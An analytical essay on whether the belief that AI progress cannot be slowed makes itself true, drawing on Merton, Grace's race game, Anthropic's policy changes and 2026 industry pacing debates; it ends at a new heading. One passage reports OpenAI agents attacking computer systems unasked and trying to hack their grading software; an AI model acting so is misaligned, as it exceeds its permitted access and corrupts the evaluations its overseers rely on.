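# Does the belief that AI progress cannot be slowed make itself true?

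## What it means for the belief to make itself true

Many of the people who build, fund or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) believe that no one can slow its progress, a view called here the inevitability claim. They say that too many companies and countries want AI, and that if one holds back, the others will go ahead anyway. The researcher Katja Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it with little thought. The campaign group PauseAI holds that the inevitability claim helps to keep AI moving, because people who are sure that an attempt to slow it will fail do not try, and AI's resulting advance at full speed seems to prove them right. Company leaders and accelerationists, who think faster AI progress is good and attempts to slow it are futile or harmful, answer that the money and the rivalry are real whatever anyone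 believes.

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that brings about its own truth. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described it as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, and the new behaviour "makes the originally false conception come true". He illustrates this with an invented bank, the Last National, which is sound in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and some two dozen workers come in midweek to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so within two days the Last National has failed and the rumour is true. Predictions can affect a bank in this way, but Merton remarks that they do not move Halley's comet.

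Another of his examples is closer to AI. Two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable", so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Whoever predicted the war then cites it as proof that they were right from the start.

People caught up in a self-fulfilling prophecy cannot easily tell it from an ordinary correct prediction. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, by the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), therefore breaks the definition into steps that can be checked. Someone believes a thing, acts on the belief, and the action makes the thing true, when it would not have been true had the person believed otherwise. The belief that AI progress cannot be slowed must therefore pass two tests. It must change what people do, and AI must advance faster than it would have without the belief. Passengers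 who believe their ship is sinking run for the lifeboats, but the ship would sink whatever they believed, so their belief is correct without having made itself true.

The test of behaviour is harder to pass than it looks, because people often hold beliefs that suit what they would do anyway. Merton applied his idea mainly to race in America. He argued that whites who thought Black Americans intellectually inferior gave them poor schools, which then produced the results that whites expected. Biggs suspects that the belief was largely a rationalisation of hatred and fear, which would have led whites to provide the same schools without it. The same may be true of a company that expects to earn a fortune from AI and says that nobody can stop it, because the money would still give it a reason to build AI if it didn't hold that belief.

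Real bank runs mostly do not meet the test of outcome. Biggs reviews studies of American bank records from before federal deposit insurance, including those of the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of the parable. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. The banks that failed in the 1930s already differed from the survivors before the panic began, and solvent banks could survive because large depositors, who knew more about their finances, continued to trust them.

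Belief can also account for part of an outcome. In an experiment that Biggs describes, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings on a music-download site without telling the users. Songs that had been ranked at the bottom gained listeners and songs that had been at the top lost them, but over time the very best songs climbed back up. Similarly, expectations may account for some of the speed of AI progress, and AI's usefulness for the rest.

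Even a belief that passes both tests may survive refutation. Merton had little faith in educational campaigns against false beliefs, but a good deal in institutions. In the years around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations. In the twelve years after the federal government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28, because depositors no longer had reason to panic. In a footnote, Merton also mentions a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour in a way that makes it fail. For example, telling people that no one can stop AI might frighten some of them into trying to stop it.

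### Versions of the inevitability claim

People who say that no one can slow AI may mean that someone will build very powerful AI sooner or later. They may mean that nothing anyone does will delay it, even by a year. Or they may mean that one company or country cannot slow AI alone, since the rest would carry on. These claims need different evidence, and speakers often argue for one and conclude another.

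In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) carefully stated the claim of eventual arrival, which he called the technological completion conjecture. As long as scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that research advances on a broad front, so if funders neglect one line of work, its results will still come by an indirect route, or progress elsewhere will make that line so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He says the conjecture could be false if a technology is physically possible but too hard for any amount of effort, or if people could build it but never do, even though research in general goes on.

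The conjecture includes no dates. Bostrom expressly allows that funding one kind of research over another brings some capabilities sooner. He thinks the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a great deal to how things turn out, and he adds that people who obtain a capability need not use it. Elsewhere in the same paper, he observes that one may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour into her journey and still know where she will be after five. Someone who accepts the whole conjecture can therefore believe both that AI will come and that people could delay it by decades.

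The history of penicillin counts against the idea that a technology's value determines when it will be developed. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. No one was trying to hold penicillin back. The comparison with AI is limited, since penicillin in the 1930s had nothing like the investment that AI has now.

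It is an old mistake to infer that a technology cannot be delayed because it will eventually arrive. Grace quotes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a research field because of what might grow out of it. Scientists protest that the cuts "will not stop progress" because, if the technology is feasible, somebody somewhere will develop it. Bostrom seems to describe this reasoning without accepting it. The scientists' premise is about whether the technology will ever exist, but the policymaker wanted to know whether her cuts would make any difference, and they would even if they only delayed the technology.

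Bostrom's own answer to her predicament dates from *Existential Risks* (2002). He judged it probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but said that people can still affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for instance, this would mean developing vaccines and sensors first and delaying biological warfare agents as long as possible.

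This advice does not always favour slower AI. Michael Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that in 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up. Bostrom argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point "no matter what", and that an early superintelligence could help with other threats, such as self-replicating nanomachines. Nielsen doubts that anyone can sort technologies so neatly. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield sounded defensive, but many analysts thought it would make a nuclear first strike more likely.

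Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which he keeps even though they would not stop a determined burglar. He finds it plausible that opposition to nuclear power made certain kinds of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them, in which case commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment. If he is right, some commercial pressure depends on what people believe, though defenders of the inevitability claim treat it as independent of belief.

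The claim that no one can slow AI by acting alone is the most plausible of the three for the next few years. Grace quotes a bleak version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. He wrote that if the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later, and that if every powerful developer held back together, that too would only postpone the end. Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic as anyone in this debate, but even he describes restraint as causing some delay.

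The claim does not explain why the others would carry on. They may want AI for its own sake, or each may be going ahead because it expects the rest to. In the second case expectations are part of the cause, although Biggs would hesitate to call the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. He reserves the term for cases in which at least some of those involved mistake the cause of what they see. That excludes British drivers, who know that they keep to the left because other British drivers do. A developer that says openly that it races because its rivals race is in much the same position. The two tests still apply to it, since a change in what everyone expected could change what everyone did.

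### Grace's essay and its reception

Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022 on the website of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. She wrote mainly for people who already feared that AI might wipe out humanity. In her experience, they talked readily about not speeding AI up but hardly at all about actively slowing it down, though she cautions that this is a "one-person window" on a large community. Her use of "slowing" includes a general fall in funding, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a stop to certain kinds of research until there is good reason to think them safe.

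Grace's main complaint is that people who were ambitious about alignment were not ambitious about slowing AI. They had spent years on alignment, the problem of building AI that does what its makers intend, and had met its enormous difficulties with enthusiasm. Some of them hoped to design a superhuman machine of perfect goodness. Yet they found it unrealistic to persuade a large number of people to hold off building the dangerous kind. Grace writes that if Yudkowsky had brought the same attitude to alignment in 2005, he would have seen the obstacles and given up. She says it is far from obvious that slowing AI is harder than making such machines safe before anyone else builds unsafe ones, though she does not say it is easy.

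Grace's "weak guess" is that this happens because people who reason about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. They count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay, a regulation that misses some dangerous project as worthless, and a finite cost as nothing against the economic incentives. On this account, they go from believing that AI will arrive eventually to believing that it cannot be delayed, without noticing the step. Grace admits that this may be unfair. Some people do have an argument for the step, which is that rivals would quickly fill any gap, and her own models of races between developers bear on how good that argument is.

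Much coordinated behaviour involves no treaty, though she thinks her opponents picture one that every country signs and then feels tempted to break. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it is a bad idea. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among people who find them handsome, because it is not customary. Researchers might likewise avoid work that their colleagues had come to think shameful, and countries with similar worries might pass similar laws without consulting one another. She guesses, though she concedes she has little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would slow AI progress considerably.

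The sand example is weaker than the clothes example. It applies to AI only if people agree that building advanced AI is bad for the builder, and a great many think the opposite. The clothes example relies on social disapproval, which can work without that agreement, though it has seldom had to deter people from pursuing profits this large.

Grace's first-pass answer to whether anyone should try to slow some AI research is a strong "probably", and she says she could support or oppose any particular measure in the near term. She grants that humanity will probably not avoid human-level AI forever and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, but she thinks that delay could be worthwhile. During that time, safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and the public could change its mind, which it can do fast, as it did about the coronavirus in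 February 2020.

On the two tests, the essay provides testimony about behaviour but no direct evidence about outcome, meaning whether AI would have advanced more slowly had people tried to slow it. Grace saw people drop the subject because they thought slowing AI was hopeless. But she also saw other motives: a wish to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring, friendships with AI researchers, a dislike of conflict, and interest in the problem. Any of these could keep a person from trying to slow AI, and that person could then cite inevitability as a respectable reason. Most of the people she describes worried about AI and were on the edge of the industry.

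The essay does seem to have influenced them. In later reviews, readers called it influential, and one recalled a large shift in strategy at about the time it appeared, when slowing AI became a much more common goal. This is some evidence that the old belief had been holding people back, but the essay's effect is hard to separate from that of other events, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT three weeks earlier. Another reader remembered suggesting to Yudkowsky in July 2021 that risky research ought to become embarrassing, and being told that human psychology does not work that way. The reader had since decided that it depended on culture, which could have developed differently.

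The reader who recalled the shift in strategy ranked the essay among the most important of 2022 but worried about the allies it had attracted. Arguments about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation were winning support for slowing AI, and the same arguments would have counted against many technologies that had made people better off.

One could also accept that people can slow AI but object that they shouldn't. If the money available for computing hardware grows every year, whether or not anyone trains larger models, computing power will accumulate during a delay, and developers can use it all at once when work resumes. The resulting jump in progress would make it easier for one party to get far ahead, and more likely that people will trust systems that are more powerful than they realise. Grace lists these considerations herself and replies that they are plausible but could be wrong; she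 knew of no analysis that settled the question. Much would depend on how AI was slowed. Limits on the production and sale of chips, which are among the measures she suggests, would leave less hardware to accumulate. The objection also doesn't support the belief that delay is impossible, because hardware can only accumulate in this way if somebody manages to cause a delay.

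## How expecting rivals to build AI becomes a reason to build it

Grace admits that some people who call a slowdown hopeless have an argument, which is that a company or country that holds back leaves AI development to its rivals. They often call this an arms race, a comparison Grace tests with a two-player game. The game can be used to work out when expecting a rival to build AI is a reason to build it, and when it makes no difference.

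### Grace's race game

Each player either builds AI or passes. Building costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. If that were all, this would be an ordinary arms race, and each player would do better to build whatever the other did. Grace then adds the danger that AI destroys everything. If anyone builds, then with probability p both players lose their 10 units. If both build and the world survives, neither takes anything from the other. A player's expected payoffs are:

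| | Rival builds | Rival passes |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| Player passes | −10 | 0 |

A player who builds alone spends 1 to build, then loses 10 if there is a disaster, which has probability p, and gains 10 otherwise. The average payoff is 9 − 20p. A player who doesn't build while the other does loses 10 whether or not there is a disaster, because without one the loss is to the rival.

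Grace works through the game only for a p of 0, 0.5 and 1, but we can use her payoffs to derive a general formula. Suppose a player thinks the rival will build with probability q. The expected payoff of building is q(−1 − 10p) + (1 − q)(9 − 20p), and that of passing is −10q. The first exceeds the second by 9 − 20p + 10pq, so building is the better choice whenever q is above 2 − 0.9/p.

If p is below 0.45, this threshold is below zero, and building is the better choice even for a player who is certain that the rival will pass, so the players' beliefs about each other make no difference. At p = 0.4, both build and each can expect to lose 5, when they would have lost nothing if both had passed. They need an enforced agreement to avoid this loss, because either player would gain by building while the other passed. If p is above 0.9, the threshold is above 1, and passing is the better choice even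 for a player who is certain that the rival will build.

The belief that a rival will build AI can make itself true only when p is between 0.45 and 0.9, because in that range each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At p = 0.5 a player should build if the rival is more than 20% likely to, and at p = 0.6 if the rival is more than 50% likely to. Two players who trust each other to pass will both pass and lose nothing, but at the same level of danger they will both build if each expects the other to. At p = 0.5, each can then expect to lose 6. Game theorists call this a coordination game, since each player does best by doing what the other does.

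Grace says she made up the numbers, and one of them matters a great deal. In her game, the end of the world is no worse than losing to a rival. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10 and nothing else changes, the band in which the best choice depends on the rival stretches from about 8% to 90%. At a 10% chance of disaster, building is then the better choice only if the rival is more than 20% likely to build. According to Grace, the median machine-learning researcher in surveys puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%, which on these payoffs is in the band or just below it. Someone who puts the chance at 1% is well below it. The accelerationists' strongest argument is that if AI is nearly safe and very valuable, building it is the better choice whatever anyone expects others to do.

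The game also assumes that the players choose once, are equally strong and agree about p. Players who meet repeatedly can pass at first and build later if the other does, and a player with a long lead can stop for a while without losing it. Disagreement about the danger, however, makes things worse. Suppose one player puts p at 0.3 and the other at 0.6. The optimist builds regardless, and the pessimist knows this and builds too. The pessimist's belief about the rival is true whatever the pessimist does, like that of the passengers on the sinking ship, and only a change in the optimist's view of the danger would help.

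In a more elaborate model, Grace lets each player divide its effort between safety and speed. In one case, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and the rival would make somewhat worse use of victory. The player's best choice in the model is still to put everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first. Half of the benefit of its safety work carries over to the rival, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory of its own. Grace thinks these models probably aren't very good, and the best choice changes with the assumptions. She claims only that the models are better than the intuition that one must race.

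In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. They found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the risk of disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, the risk also grew as teams learned more about one another's capabilities and their own. But secrecy is not a general remedy, because the effect depends on what kind of information is shared. In this model, teams learn who is ahead, which can tempt them to cut corners. In Grace's game, players need to know what their rivals intend, because learning that a rival means to pass makes it safer to pass.

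### "Someone else would build it anyway"

Company leaders who fear AI but build it anyway tend to argue that others would build it if they stopped, and that they will build it more carefully than those others would. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that holding back from AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, though he also thinks it reckless to build AI too quickly.

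Grace's game leaves out differences in carefulness, since p is the same whoever builds. A company that lowers the danger by taking part has more reason to build than the game implies. But a company can also raise the danger by making everyone hurry. Writing for Time in 2023, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One of them reasons that sprinting might break the ice and drown everyone, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and he can sprint more carefully than Bob. In the version of the game where destruction costs 100, the danger added by joining in can be reason enough to pass, even when a rival is certain to build. If the rival building alone brings a 10% chance of disaster, a player should pass if joining in would push that chance above 18%.

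Grace also points out that whether Meta beats Microsoft in the AI race hardly matters to most people, but may matter a lot to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. She thinks talk of an arms race supports their claim that they must pursue their own interests. If she is right, some of them use "someone else would" as an excuse, and would build AI even if they expected no one else to.

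Anthropic is the clearest case of a company changing its plans because of what it expected rivals to do. Its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that pledge in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, contains the same passage, including the concession.

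The new policy still provides for delay in two cases. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, it will wait until its own precautions are as good. Without either kind of evidence, it does not promise to wait, so doubt about rivals counts in favour of going ahead. As in a coordination game, two companies with this policy could both go ahead because neither knew enough about the other, even if both would rather have waited.

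It is less clear how much the change altered what Anthropic would have done. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point to a footnote in the old policy that let the company lower its protections if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund agree that rivals are a real problem, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. But many companies modelled their own safety policies on Anthropic's, and they fear that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken them. If that happens, Anthropic's expectation that its rivals would be careless will have helped make some of them careless.

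### The calls for pacing

Less than seven months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic was calling for the industry to slow down. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei argued for pacing, by which he means holding back gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without ending training. His first reason is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI was helping to build its successors. His second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried, among other things, to hack the software that graded them. Amodei says a slowdown made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

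His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, those governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

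Within nine hours, Elon Musk had written "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also endorsed the essay's direction (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). None of them proposed halting AI. Altman said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

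David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and until March the White House's head of AI policy, asked why Anthropic and OpenAI needed anyone's help to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them that they were the frontier of AI development, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He said they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and stop asking for a system of official approval. He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

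Sacks's challenge is awkward for anyone who says that nobody can slow AI, because a few companies do most of the work at the frontier, and each decides how fast to train its own models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also says that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But the problem in Grace's game remains, because a company that slows down on Sacks's advice still has to guess what Meta and the Chinese developers will do. According to Berkowitz, Sacks himself was among those warning that day that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up.

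### The race with China

Trump answered the next day. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he grants that AI needs some regulation, but says that the United States is ahead of China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also wanted "some guardrails", but not if they meant losing America's edge. Both men assume that one country will win at the other's expense. Grace objects that if the AI is uncontrollable, the winner may be the AI rather than either country.

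Even if China is racing, American companies have some room to slow down. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as saying that if they slow by more than their lead over Chinese companies, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". This implies that they could slow by less without falling behind. The argument for never slowing therefore requires a Chinese rival so close behind that any delay would hand over the lead, but Trump was boasting that the American lead was large.

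These statements offer little evidence that China is racing to the same goal. Berkowitz observes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, which suggests that Chinese developers did not mean to slow down then. But Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that China is pursuing its own governance of AI, and in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A government can regulate AI and exchange warnings about accidents while still trying to build the most powerful systems, so none of this settles what China wants. It also doesn't show whether China would slow down if it expected the United States to do so, which is what Americans would most need to know.

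Grace argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, then China is in an excellent position to restrain it, because China could propose that both countries slow down and the Americans would accept. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, told reporters he hoped people in China would reach the same conclusion he had. Their reasoning depends on American leaders already wanting to slow down. Trump gave little sign of wanting to, and blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that "won't happen". In the terms of the game, he seemed to put p so low that Chinese restraint would not change his choice.

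### The White House accord and Amodei's second essay

The White House settled on self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the name Trump now wants for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

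None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The outside audits could eventually supply the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's policy requires before the company will delay, but they don't assure anyone that the others will slow down. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products on the day of the signing. That same week, Reuters described a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

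By November, Amodei wanted legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely; if Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, he says, it would stop. The benefits and the prospect of safety are reasons not to want a pause, but they don't affect whether one is possible. The point about authoritarian states is a reason to think a pause is infeasible only if those states would refuse to join. Amodei thus no longer claims that nobody can slow AI, but he still claims that nobody can stop it.

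He also describes how expectations can push companies towards caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience of hiring. A practice that attracts staff is also easier to copy than one that delays a company's progress by months.

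### Whether anything slowed

On 18 August, almost a month before Amodei's essay, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October that had fallen short in alignment tests. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

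Released models still kept improving. In November, Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from 169 and above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled it later that month. OpenAI had paused twice and abandoned a release without losing its place at the front, which counts against the idea that a company will fall behind if it pauses alone, even briefly. But the scores also show no sign of a slowdown across the industry. They can't rule one out, since companies might have advanced even faster without the new precautions, and pauses of a week or two would barely affect the index.

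It is also hard to say how much of the September reversal came from companies changing their expectations of one another, because fear of AI was rising at the same time. Berkowitz describes a public panicked by predictions of doom and legislators who, 51 days before an election, had discovered that they could gain politically by cracking down. He suggests that endorsing a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher one imposed from outside. Amodei's own two reasons concern the danger of AI, not his rivals' intentions. In Grace's game, a player who comes to think that p is higher may stop building without changing its expectations of the other players.

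Zuckerberg's response fits that reading. Within a day, three of his main competitors had joined Amodei in supporting a slowdown, which should have made it safer for Meta to slow down too. Zuckerberg, who is more optimistic about AI than they are, still objected.

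## How the belief affects lawmakers, campaigners and the public

If a law bound every developer, none would have to guess what the others will do. But legislators would have to pass it, and critics of the claim that AI progress is inevitable think the claim discourages them from trying. In the critics' account, people hear that nothing can stop AI, so they don't ask their representatives to slow it. The representatives see no demand for rules and work on other issues. AI companies then carry on at full speed, and the absence of rules looks like proof that nobody can slow AI. This can happen even if no one fears a rival, as long as people expect any attempt to slow AI to fail.

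### PauseAI's argument

PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty to pause work on the most advanced general AI. Its *The Feasibility of a Pause* warns that being too sure of our own powerlessness can only act as a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes call the belief that no one can stop the AI race "a major reason no one tries".

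One hypothetical example describes a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on the dangers of AI, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would use up political capital and mean a fight with an industry that her own government is trying to attract. Her constituents write to her about other things, and she tells herself that if AI mattered, they would write to her about it. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

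Neither politician thinks AI is unstoppable. They lack pressure from voters, so the belief that AI can't be stopped matters here only if it explains why voters don't write to them. Voters may instead have never heard of the danger, or may care more about something else. Da Rui and Fournes themselves say that most people are unaware of it. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* mentions powerlessness only near the end of a long list of obstacles, after fear of ridicule, the habit of assuming life will go on as normal, and the difficulty of the subject.

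Meindertsma said in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024) that many people who hear that AI might kill everyone go straight into denial, partly because they have no way to prevent that outcome. PauseAI suggests protests and letters to representatives partly because people may find bad news easier to believe if they can do something about it. If he is right, feeling helpless can make people doubt the danger as well as the chance of averting it.

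In WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, responds to a clip of Dario Amodei telling Fox News that "we can't stop the bus". Amodei argues that other American companies would continue if Anthropic stopped, and that China would win if they all stopped. Elmore calls this "the most exculpating narrative" and an excuse for doing something bad. She also thinks it is false. She says Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, so they are like a water-skier who can never overtake the boat. That would give American companies room to slow down, but only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on them.

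She says that members of the public often react to AI by asking what anyone can do, because they feel powerless or assume that the people in charge know something they don't. She advises people to say openly that they do not feel helpless and will vote on the issue. This could work like a bank run in reverse, with each person who speaks up making speaking up seem less pointless to the next.

Elmore's best evidence that the belief changes behaviour concerns campaigners. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalls that people working on AI safety had not sought popular support or government regulation because they assumed that the public would not understand and that politicians would think them crazy. Polls in the spring of 2023 persuaded her that they were wrong. But *Overton window shift amnesia* reports that experts in Berkeley still told her a pause was "all but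 impossible, technically and politically". When she pointed to the polls, they answered that the public did not care enough about the issue. Grace had described much the same attitude a few months earlier. Both women knew the same community, though, so their accounts support each other but show little about anyone outside it.

In the next step of the loop, politicians can see no demand where there is a good deal of it. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a volunteer in Australia describes spending about six hours on a first email to a politician, then hearing from a staff member that no constituent had ever raised AI. This seemed implausible because surveys showed that most Australians were worried. The volunteer later concluded that being concerned and contacting a politician are different things. The story doesn't show whether people had kept quiet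 out of fatalism.

### The 2023 pause letter

The polls that changed Elmore's mind followed an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

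Many people objected that a pause was not feasible, because companies would not trust one another to keep to it and other countries would not join. Others doubted that it would be useful. Six months is a short time to solve problems that had occupied researchers for years. Amodei's later complaint that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers also applies directly to the letter.

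Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate later that year among people who all thought AI dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse. Some favoured delaying a pause until AI was more advanced, so that researchers could learn as much as possible before they stopped. Elmore told The Inside View that this was like planning to brake just before a cliff without knowing where the cliff is. She added that governments work slowly, so campaigners have to ask for a law long before they need it.

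No leading company paused in response to the letter, and Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, the same year. The letter's failure shows that companies under no obligation to stop did not stop when asked. It does not prove that nobody can slow AI, because the moratorium, which was meant for the case where companies did not pause voluntarily, was never tried.

The letter changed what some people, including Elmore, thought they could ask for. By June 2026, Anthropic was arguing that everyone would benefit from a way to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes this argument critically because the project disputes the underlying prediction that self-improving AI will become all-powerful.

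### Who gains from the claim

Scholars of technology and society have long criticised technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and people can only adapt to it. One of their complaints is that this idea hides the people who choose which technologies to build and who profit from them. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff calls the doctrine that a world of connected, data-collecting devices is certain to come "inevitabilism". She argues that it makes particular companies' commercial plans look like a force of nature, so people adapt to plans they might have refused.

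*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells an older example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that let large farms harvest tomatoes cheaply, and an estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared. An organisation representing farmworkers sued university officials for spending public money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. Many people dismissed the workers as enemies of progress. Yet the workers could have accepted that the harvest would eventually be mechanised and still objected to spending public money on it.

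Winner also observed that people have most choice about a technology when it is new. Later, equipment, investment and habit make the early decisions hard to reverse. This suggests that the inevitability claim can also make itself true more slowly. Legislators who leave AI alone because they think it is unstoppable may find years later that it has become much harder to stop. Da Rui and Fournes similarly argue that the more governments build AI companies' systems into public infrastructure, the more they will lose by restraining those companies.

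Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the claim that AI progress is inevitable to people who expected machines to surpass humans. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that this was more certain than how it would happen. Ten years later, he added that competition would drive people to build such machines, since they would stop at nothing to be first. Supporters of the inevitability claim now rely most on this argument, but Vinge had reached his conclusion before he made it. Fisher and Severini argue that such forecasts depend more on a person's view of history than on technical knowledge. Yet political leaders often defer to AI experts about them, and the public, who mostly know little about how AI works, follow the views of prominent people.

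The claim that AI progress cannot be slowed could be true even if companies profit from making it. But lawmakers have a reason to ask for evidence when they hear it from a company that would have to obey the rules they are considering.

### Six hearings in the Senate

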